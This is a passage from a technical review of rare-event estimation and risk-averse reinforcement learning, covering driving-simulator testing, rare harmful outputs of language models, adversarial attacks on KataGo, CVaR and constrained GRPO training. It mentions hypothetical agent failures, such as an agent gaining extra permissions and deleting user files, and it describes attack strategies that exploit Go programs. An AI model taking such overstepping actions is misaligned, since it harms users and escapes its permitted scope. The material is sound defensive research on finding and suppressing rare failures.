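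The full testing system was tried on a simulated car driving 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests in ordinary traffic and about 3 of every 1,000 with the trained traffic, so the average crash with the trained traffic had a weight of about 1/20,000. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic. The weighted results also matched those from ordinary simulated traffic in the types of crash and the speeds involved.

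When the team collected data with the policy it was training, the simulated crash rate rose during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the car's true crash rate. Collecting data with a separate, fixed policy avoided the underestimate.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They report that the estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. They left training the car on the crashes they found to future work.

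The connection between rare-event sampling and reinforcement learning is general. In physics, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) showed in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* that finding the best way to generate rare trajectories is equivalent to a form of regularized reinforcement learning.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

An AI agent built on a language model chooses its words and actions partly at random, so it may do something harmful on one run in a billion. With a billion users, such failures could be common. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs to estimate that probability to within 10%.

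In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a modified copy of the model instead of a simulator. They adjust the copy's parameters until it often produces the rare event. They then sample outputs from the copy and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

The training objective rewards the copy for a measurable sign of the event and penalizes it for departing from the original model. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting files, for example, the sign could be the probability of issuing a delete command. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size is below a target and relaxes it when the size is above the target.

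The main danger is that the copy learns only some of the ways the event can happen. If the event has two equally likely causes and the copy makes only one of them frequent, almost every estimate will be about half the true probability. The effective sample size won't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the outputs the copy produced. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the penalty can't recover causes that the chosen sign of the event leaves out.

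The tests covered more than 300 events and two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the main class of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the copy is counted. With the smaller model and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

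These events were much simpler than an agent's real failures. Most consisted of a particular token, a word or part of a word, appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately by another method. An agent's failure may depend on thousands of tokens, and the weights become less stable as the text gets longer. Yang and colleagues also describe a related method by Angell and colleagues, which steers a model's internal activations. For harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

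### Training on rare positions in Go

Apart from OFFER, these methods find or count failures, but an agent still has to learn to avoid them. Learning to avoid failures has been well studied in programs that play Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, so it rarely trains on positions its own style of play doesn't produce.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the *cyclic attack*, which exploits this. The opponent leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The attack works even when KataGo uses ten million search steps per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

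In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that a simple method of judging whether a group is safe may work in more than 99.9% of positions. Training would then do little to make the network learn a more accurate method. The developer put the probability that this explanation was broadly right at over 70%.

In December 2022, the KataGo project began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, and it later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. The games continued under the normal rules, so the values need no correction weights, as with sampling by state alone.

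Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this worked. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the adversary. It won no games against the retrained program, but after further training, which used 8% as much computation as the defence, it won 92%. Its new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

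They also found a different weakness, the *gift attack*. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added both kinds of position to the training data in February 2024, but another cyclic attack still beat the May 2024 version in most games.

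Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. In the second, they trained a new program with a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability. The table gives the share of games that new adversaries won and the amount of search the defending program used per move.

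| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries with enough search. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training window long enough to hold data from every round, which fits the earlier findings on replay buffers. KataGo retained what it had learned but didn't generalize to close variations that people find no harder to defend against. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the defence, but its low win rate against deeper search shows that the training helped.

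The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional network isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses may never expose a mistake. Since defending against any fixed attack took little computation, they suggest that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

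### Unknown events and simulator errors

KataGo trains in a perfect simulator because Go's rules are exact. Most simulators are approximate. Importance weights correct for event rates that the designer changed on purpose, but not for the simulator's errors.

The simulator can't supply the true event rate, so the designer may get it wrong. Frank and colleagues assume that the designer knows the rate, and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. Suppose the risky action actually fails once in 1,000 tries, but the designer believes it fails once in 20,000 and simulates it with failures half the time. The weighted estimate is then +0.5, and the agent takes the risky action. After 1,000 simulated trials, the standard error is only about 0.05, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

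The same error arises if the simulator has the right rate for one cause of failure but omits the others. If the cause it includes accounts for only one failure in 20, the estimate is again +0.5. Reweighting can't correct this, because the omitted failures never appear in the data. Feng and colleagues describe a standard scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers. Their tests focus on two, road geometry and moving vehicles, and largely leave out others such as weather and temporary changes to the road. They also ran their comparison with ordinary traffic in simulation, so it checks the weights but can't reveal hazards that the simulator lacks.

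More simulated trials would only make the wrong estimate more precise. To correct it, a designer needs real data on how often failures happen and what causes them. Those data are scarce because failures are rare, which is also why the simulator was needed.

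## Objectives that give more weight to the worst outcomes

Most of the methods described so far try to estimate the average return accurately. A designer can instead change the objective so that bad outcomes get more weight than their probability, or limit how often failures may happen. Either way, the learner reacts more strongly to the failures it has seen, but it doesn't see more of them.

### Conditional value at risk

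*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. For the risky action at α = 1%, this fraction contains every failure (0.1% of trials), and successes fill the other 0.9%:

CVaR = (0.001 × (−10,000) + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 ≈ −999

The mean is −9. When failures are rarer than α, CVaR is what the action's average would be if failures were 1/α times as common, which here means one trial in ten.

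An agent that maximizes the mean rejects an action with a once-in-1,000 loss only if the loss exceeds 999, while an agent that maximizes CVaR at the 1% level rejects it if the loss exceeds 9. The milder version of the risky action, which loses 500, has a CVaR of −49, so the second agent rejects it even though it is worth +0.5 on average.

Unlike CVaR, *value at risk* is the single outcome at the edge of the worst fraction. For the risky action at 1%, that outcome is +1, so an agent maximizing value at risk would take it. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, warn that a single quantile doesn't reflect anything beyond it and may fail to penalize catastrophes.

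CVaR can't help a learner that has seen no failures. In 37% of batches of 1,000 risky trials, nothing fails, so the ten worst outcomes are all +1, and the mean and the CVaR are both +1. The CVaR estimate is −999 with one failure and −1,999 with two. Each recorded failure counts a hundred times as much in the CVaR as in the mean, and the sampling noise grows by the same factor.

### Learning from the worst episodes only

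The standard CVaR policy gradient samples N episodes and updates the policy using only the worst fraction:

∇CVaR ≈ (1/αN) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the cutoff return for the worst fraction of the batch. 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] is 1 for episodes in that fraction and 0 for the rest, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the sum of the usual policy-gradient terms for the episode's actions.

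With α = 1% and batches of 1,000 trials, half of them risky, 61% of batches contain no failures. REINFORCE would then make the risky action more likely, but the CVaR gradient leaves the policy unchanged because the ten worst returns are all 0, and so is q. If one trial fails, it is the only one with a non-zero weight, and it counts 100 times as much as it would in an average over the whole batch, so the successes no longer offset it.

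This protection weakens if the policy already takes the risky action almost every time. With fewer than ten safe choices in the batch, q is +1. If nothing fails, the safe choices have the worst outcomes, and the update makes them less likely.

The method also wastes data. At α = 1%, it discards 99% of episodes, which makes the gradient noisy. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that sampling directly from the worst fraction α of episodes would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value.

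### Blindness to success

The discarded episodes are also the most successful ones, so the learner may never find out what works. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away an exponentially distributed number of points with a mean of 32. The average loss from crossing is therefore 6.4 points overall, but about 76 in the worst 5% of cases. The short route is best on average, but a longer one is best when routes are judged by their worst 5% of outcomes.

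The standard CVaR gradient failed to learn the long route. The agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes ranked among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target. They all scored −32, so Rᵢ − q was zero and the policy stopped changing.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that this trap is hard to escape. If the worst fraction β of returns are all equal, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

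n e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance is below one in ten million even over a million updates.

Their remedy combines a schedule with a sampler. The schedule starts by training on every episode (α = 100%) and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. The sampler uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly shifts the training conditions towards those that produced the worst returns, such as an expensive guard. Importance weights correct for the shift. In the maze, the learner found the long route only with both parts. With the sampler alone, it still ignored the successful episodes, and with the schedule alone, it settled on the short route.

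In another experiment, a car had to closely follow an erratically driven car without hitting it. The leading car braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and the target was the worst 1% of returns. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with the ordinary policy gradient. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than the ordinary one, even on CVaR.

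The sampler needs some control over the training conditions, as the simulator methods did. Greenberg and colleagues clip the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler raised the risky action's failure rate to 50%, each failure would get a weight of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.002.

### Using every episode

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep all the episodes but cap each return at a value C. They proved that the best policy under this objective is also the best for CVaR if C equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy. In the risky-action example, the best CVaR policy is to play safe, which returns 0, so C is 0. Unlike clipping rewards to ±1, this cap doesn't shrink the loss from a failure, which still counts as −10,000. A success counts as 0, so the risky action averages −10.

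Each method had six runs on a harder version of the guarded maze. The standard CVaR gradient never reached the goal. A version built on PPO found the best CVaR policy twice, found the short route once and failed three times. Return capping found the best CVaR policy in all six runs.

But the correct cap depends on a policy the learner hasn't found yet, so the algorithm estimates the cap during training and never lets the estimate fall below a minimum. In the mazes, results depended heavily on that minimum. Setting the minimum to the theoretically correct cap worked worst, because the agent settled on the short route before it discovered the long one.

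Luo and Delage instead add a second gradient that uses every episode to improve the quantiles inside the worst fraction. They compared the methods on a similar maze, with ten runs each. With 20 episodes per update and α = 10%, the standard gradient used only two episodes at a time, and it failed again. Return capping reached high returns but didn't always take the safe route, while the new method quickly settled on it. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary start.

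The danger is common in these mazes. The guard appears in a fifth of episodes, and in Luo and Delage's maze every visit to the dangerous square gives a random reward. The results are therefore about learning caution from many examples, and a one-in-1,000 failure would be a much harder test.

### Critics that predict a distribution

A *distributional critic* predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average, so an agent can calculate CVaR directly from the critic's output. Many of these critics predict a fixed set of evenly spaced quantiles, which can miss a rare event. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at 0.25%, above the risky action's failure rate of 0.1%. Even with unlimited data, all 200 predictions are +1, and so are the mean and every CVaR calculated from them. With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest prediction is −10,000 and the mean is correct.

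Extreme quantiles are also hard to estimate. For N samples, the variance of a quantile estimate at level τ is roughly

τ(1 − τ) / (N f²)

where f is the probability density at that quantile. In a thin tail, f is tiny and the error is large. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, address this by fitting a curve to the tail. They rely on a theorem that covers a broad class of distributions. As a threshold moves further into the tail, the amounts by which losses exceed it approach a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

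P(excess > x) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability of very large excesses falls as their size increases. The learner has to estimate only these two numbers from all the losses beyond the threshold, and can then assign probabilities to losses worse than any it has seen.

But the extrapolation depends heavily on ξ. Suppose the threshold marks the worst 4% of returns and σ is 1. The one-in-10,000 loss is 6 beyond the threshold if ξ is 0, but 38 beyond it if ξ is 0.5. Only 40 of 1,000 returns fall in this tail, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, and an estimate of 0.25 would be compatible with both 0 and 0.5.

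The method also assumes that moderate losses and catastrophes follow the same curve. Small skids may help predict large ones, but not a brake failure. The theorem doesn't cover the risky action, because that action has no outcomes between +1 and −10,000. NS and colleagues also fit the curve to samples from their critic rather than to raw returns, so if the critic has missed the failures, the curve will have the same error.

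A test with a simulated running robot varied how often a penalty occurred. At each step above a speed limit, the robot lost 50 points with a fixed probability. The table shows how often the trained agents exceeded the limit.

| Probability of the penalty | Extreme-value critic | Quantile critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.4% of steps | 30.2% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 41.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 14.0% |

The extreme-value critic did much better at every rate, but its performance depended on the threshold. When NS and colleagues fitted the curve to the worst 10% of returns instead of the worst 4%, the agent exceeded the limit in 35% of steps instead of 2.9%. The penalties also weren't very rare. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that spent a third of its 100,000 training steps above the limit would get about 1,000 penalties. All the baselines were risk-averse, so the test doesn't show how an agent maximizing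 the mean would have done.

### Limits on how often failures happen

Constrained methods, such as the version of GRPO that Girgis and colleagues tested, set a limit d on the average of a separate failure cost. The agent then maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − d)

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned weight on the cost. λ rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

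When failures are rare, the penalty weight λ falls after most updates. Suppose each failure of the risky action counts as 1, the limit is one failure in 10,000 trials, and the algorithm updates λ after every 1,000 trials with a step size of η = 10,000. A batch with one failure raises λ by 9, and a batch with none lowers it by 1. The agent prefers the safe action when λ is above 999 and the risky one when it is below. If a failure occurs when λ is near 999, the agent takes the safe action for about nine batches. Those batches contain no failures, so λ drops below 999 and the agent takes the risky action again.

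This is how the method is supposed to work, because a limit on the average still allows some failures. A designer who doesn't want the agent to fail as often as the limit allows can set d to zero. Each failure then raises the penalty λ permanently, and the agent eventually gives up the milder action too.

Real policies also respond to λ with a delay, which can cause larger swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this happens because the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. It keeps rising until the cost has fallen to the limit, and by then it is so high that it pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and by then it is too low.

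Stooke and colleagues reduced these swings by adding one term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing, as engineers do in PID controllers. When failures are rare, both terms would mostly react to chance, because the measured cost is zero in most batches and jumps when something fails. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 74% fewer violations with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances. This method tightens the limit gradually from the initial cost level, so it suits problems where each violation is a catastrophe poorly, since it permits more violations early on.

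Even a well-behaved multiplier controls only the average cost. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its own method, Sauté, includes the remaining cost budget in the agent's observations. The table shows the cost per episode during training.

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
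| Multiplier on the average cost | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier on the average cost | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Constraint on the cost's CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a lower average cost than the unconstrained agent but a worse 99th percentile. The plain multiplier performed about as well as PID overall, even after much tuning.

How well a multiplier λ works also depends on the critic that predicts the cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if λ grows more slowly than the number of updates. But it also gives an example in which the critic predicts zero cost for an unsafe action. λ then grows without bound while the policy stays unsafe, because λ times zero is still zero. This is another reason to train the cost critic on more of the rare events, as Li and Okhrin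 did.

Some algorithms use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse. The network can penalize safe states near a hazard, and as the policy changes, it can lose the penalties it had learned for states that are still dangerous. To address this, the paper adds a penalty on the squared violation. *CSPO* (2026) reports that such penalties can themselves cause rapid multiplier growth and oscillation in deep reinforcement learning.

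*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a constrained DQN whose multiplier failed to keep violations within a 1% budget. In a pendulum task, the best saved version violated the safety condition 8% of the time, and the final version 43%. The standard deviation across runs was 49 percentage points, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others stayed mostly safe. An alternative that overrode unsafe actions had no violations by design.

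### The case for the average

A constraint is closely related to an ordinary penalty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that ordinary algorithms can solve the constrained problem by maximizing average reward minus λ times the cost, while a second process searches for the right λ. That search is useful if the designer knows how many failures are tolerable but not how bad each one is. A designer who knows that a failure is as bad as losing 10,000 units of reward can use a fixed penalty instead. A fixed penalty doesn't shrink during a period without failures, and it gives the right answer for both versions of the risky action.

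The penalty can be approximate, because any value above 999 makes the agent reject the risky action. An estimate of 2,000 or 50,000 would lead to the same choice as 10,000. However, the penalty must reach the update without clipping or standardization changing its size relative to other rewards.

The average also makes sense when an agent repeats a choice many times. In a single trial, the milder action has a CVaR of −49 at the 1% level. Over a million independent trials, its total averages about +499,000 with a standard deviation of about 16,000, and the worst 1% of totals average about +457,000. An agent that applies CVaR to each trial therefore rejects an action that is almost certain to produce a net gain over its lifetime. Whether CVaR rejects the action depends on whether an episode is defined as one trial or all million.

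This argument fails when later gains cannot make up for a loss. Mead and colleagues use a betting game in which a player starts with 16 tokens, makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but the player ends with nothing in 74% of games. The standard CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing, although a moderate strategy makes a profit even in the worst fifth of games. Return capping came closer to that strategy. In a game like this, a designer may have good reason to reject the policy with the best average even when every probability is known.

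## Rare failures in reinforcement learning of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models in maths, programming, tool use and safe behaviour. Some of the failures that worry them most appear in only one answer in thousands or millions. Each action the model takes is to choose the next token, and an answer can contain thousands of them. Whether a rare failure changes the model depends on whether it appears among the answers sampled during training, and on how the algorithm spreads the penalty over the answer's tokens.

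### What a rare behaviour contributes to GRPO

GRPO does without a critic and compares answers with one another. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a reward. In maths, this is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each answer its advantage.
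4. It assigns that advantage to every token in the answer and adjusts the tokens' probabilities with PPO's clipped update. Many versions add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model.

If a harmful behaviour appears in a share h of answers, a group of N answers contains it with probability 1 − (1 − h)^N. When h is 1 in 10,000 and N is 16, about one group in 625 contains it. (This figure and those for the other hypothetical cases below are calculated.) In one maths run in *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), the model went through 17,398 problems eight times and wrote eight answers to each problem on each pass, about 1.1 million in all. A behaviour with a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 110 times in such a run, and one with a rate of 1 in a million about once.

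When the behaviour does appear, its severity hardly affects the update. If the other 15 answers in a group of N = 16 get equal rewards, the harmful one gets an advantage of −√(N − 1), or −3.9, whatever its penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of the whole group's update as proportional to √(k(N − k))/N when k of the N answers get the higher reward. This is 0.24 for one failure in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. Averaged over all groups, including those without a harmful answer, the update against the behaviour is about 0.0004, some 1,300 times smaller than the update from an evenly split group.

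For small h, this average is about h√(N − 1), so the push weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer. Under softmax, h follows the same 1/t law as for REINFORCE, so each tenfold reduction in h takes about ten times as many updates. The push grows only slowly with group size. With the same number of answers per update, going from groups of 16 to 64 about doubles it.

This assumes that the harmful answer is the only one with a low reward. Suppose instead that eight of sixteen answers are correct, seven contain ordinary mistakes, and one fails after deleting the user's files. A right-or-wrong reward gives all eight failures the same advantage, −1. If the answer that deletes the files also solves the problem, it gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

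### Groups that teach nothing

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, this happens in a group of size N with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. For groups of eight, the probability is below 1% when the model succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time.

Such groups are common. Ellison and colleagues measured their share in maths and logic training. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a small model learning to program, which made almost no progress in roughly the first 600 steps.

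| Task and model size | Answers per group | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.7 billion parameters | 8 | 54% |
| Maths, 4 billion | 8 | 47% |
| Logic, 1.7 billion | 8 | 63% |
| Logic, 4 billion | 8 | 57% |
| Programming, 1 billion | 4 | 74% |

A common way to reduce this waste is dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws new ones. Ellison and colleagues instead ran a short trial to predict which prompts would later produce groups with mixed rewards, and used those prompts more often. For the smaller maths model, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 54% to 39%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that at a scale of hundreds of billions of parameters, about 5% of groups still had identical rewards after several fixes.

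A filter that skips prompts because their past groups were uniform could remove rare failures from training. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 62% chance that three groups of 16 answers contain no harmful ones. The filter then cannot distinguish the prompt from one that never leads to harmful answers.

Safety training is prone to uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, because a model that has already learned to refuse may refuse a harmful request in all eight sampled responses. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that too few groups in the small set had differing rewards, but it doesn't report how many did, so this explanation is untested.

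According to the same paper, GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is unsafe. This matters for behaviours that few prompts trigger, but that those prompts trigger reliably. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always triggers a harmful answer. The average rate of harmful answers is again 1 in 10,000, but all 16 answers in that prompt's group are harmful and receive identical rewards, so GRPO never learns from them, whereas an algorithm that compared answers across prompts would.

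A group of responses that all receive the same reward can still change the model if the algorithm includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. If the reference model has a rare harmful behaviour that training has suppressed, such groups might slowly restore it.

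### Rare correct answers and group size

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied a different rare event, a correct answer that the model seldom finds. They calculated how often an update changes the model without having sampled that answer. Let μ be the share of answers that are correct, and τ the share that are correct in the rare way. The probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

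Here (1 − τ)^N is the chance that the group contains no rare answer. The formula subtracts the chance that every answer is correct in a common way, (μ − τ)^N, and the chance that every answer is wrong, (1 − μ)^N, because the model learns nothing from those groups.

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the probability that a group changes the model without including the rare answer is 0.49 for groups of two, 0.92 for groups of eight and 0.08 for groups of 256. Groups of two often leave the model unchanged, and groups of 256 usually include the rare answer. Groups of eight, a common size in practice, nearly always change the model but seldom include the rare answer.

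The team then simulated a policy that chose among 128,000 answers, 10,000 of them correct. Training raised the total probability of a correct answer at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated that probability on a small subset of the correct answers. Very small and very large groups preserved more of them.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths gave a similar pattern. The table shows the average shares of test problems that the model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256).

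| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of eight, training more than tripled the success rate on one attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. The team also tracked a fixed set of correct answers that had been unlikely before training. These became even less likely at every group size, with the largest drop for groups of eight.

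F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group. The usual value of γ is 0.5, which leaves a group with seven correct answers out of eight with 35% of its normal influence and a group with one correct answer with 94%. Across three models and three training methods, F-GRPO raised the 256-attempt score in maths by 3.9 points on average without lowering the one-attempt score.

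Much of F-GRPO's gain may come from changing the model less. For the 7-billion-parameter model with groups of eight, a lower learning rate alone raised the 256-attempt score from 64.1% to 69.2%, and a KL penalty raised it to 72.0%. However, F-GRPO had a better one-attempt score than either.

### From rare successes to rare harms

None of these experiments measured a harmful behaviour. The sampling formula also applies to harmful answers, because it depends only on how many answers are sampled and how often each kind occurs. If half of all answers fail and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, about 99% of groups of eight answers change the model without containing a harmful one.

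The effect of those updates on the harmful answer is less clear. In Plyusov and colleagues' simplified model, an update with a positive total reward lowers the score of every unsampled answer, right or wrong, so rare harmful answers could become less likely along with rare correct ones. When penalties outweigh rewards, the update raises those scores instead. In a real language model, all answers also share parameters, so a harmful answer that resembles the rewarded ones might become more likely in either case. These are inferences from the simplified model's equations and have no direct experimental support.

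F-GRPO could be counterproductive for rare harms. A rare harm on a safety prompt usually appears in a group whose other answers are all good. If 15 of 16 answers are good, F-GRPO would multiply the group's advantages by 0.25, removing three quarters of the penalty on the harmful answer. A designer who wants the model to learn from such failures would need to give these groups more weight.

### Rare tokens and reused data

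Training can also miss rare events within a single answer, because PPO's ratio clip, which GRPO keeps, affects unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.1% reaches that limit at 0.12%, while one that starts at 90% never reaches it because its probability can't exceed 100%.

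*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, attributes poor results with GRPO to this effect. Tokens such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a correction, had low initial probabilities. MiniMax ran 16 rounds of updates on each batch. After the first, these tokens' ratios passed the limit, so they contributed nothing to the other 15.

CISPO, MiniMax's alternative to GRPO, limits a token's weight but never drops the token. If the limit is 1.2 and a rewarded token's probability has tripled, GRPO gives the token a weight of zero and CISPO gives it 1.2. MiniMax compared CISPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses dynamic sampling and a higher upper limit. On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's score in competition maths with half as many training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version that is still in use.

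Plyusov and colleagues' results are mixed on whether CISPO preserves rare solutions. When trained with groups of eight, two of three base models solved more maths problems within 256 attempts with CISPO than with GRPO, and the third solved slightly fewer.

GRPO stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by 20%. In MiniMax's versions, CISPO has no effective lower limit on a token's weight, so a token at half its original probability still has half its original weight. A penalty for a rare failure could therefore lower a harmful token's probability further before the algorithm discards the batch. MiniMax tested reasoning performance, but not whether CISPO removes rare failures. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) warns that although CISPO's average token weight is close to 1 throughout an answer, this doesn't prove that the model has learned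 from rare steps.

Keeping unlikely tokens can also be risky, because a few of them can dominate training when an algorithm reuses a batch (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When to Stop Reusing*). Suppose a token in a failed answer had a probability of one in a million, and other updates raise it to one in 10,000. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is now 100. PPO's clip doesn't limit this ratio for penalized tokens whose probability has risen, so the token gets 100 times its original weight.

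In tests on six models and four kinds of task, reusing batches sped up learning at first and then made performance collapse. The collapse coincided with a sudden change in the network's output layer, while the other layers stayed stable. Miao and colleagues' algorithm therefore monitors the output layer's gradient and, when it jumps, discards the update and moves on to new data. This method performed as well as or better than training that used each batch once, with up to 2.9 times the sample efficiency. But such a filter can't distinguish a harmful numerical spike from a real failure that happens to produce a large gradient, so it would discard both.

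### Good steps in failed answers

GRPO gives every token in a failed answer the same negative advantage, including tokens in sensible steps. In a group of 16 answers with one failure, each good answer has an advantage of +0.26 and the failed answer has an advantage of −3.87. If all 16 answers begin with the same step, the positive and negative advantages cancel for that step, as long as the algorithm weights all tokens equally. If a good step appears only in the failed answer, it gets the full penalty.

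In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in models that answer questions with a search engine. By step 140 of training, about 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability of correct answers fell steadily while rewards were still rising. That probability then dropped sharply, gradients exploded and training collapsed.

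In *likelihood displacement*, a penalty on a wrong answer also lowers the probability of correct answers that the network represents in a similar way. The effect is stronger when the wrong answer is unlikely, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. As the correct answers become less likely, later penalties do more damage. In one test, Deng and colleagues took models from different stages of training and applied a single GRPO update for each question. Shortly before training collapsed, more than half of these updates made the correct answers less likely.

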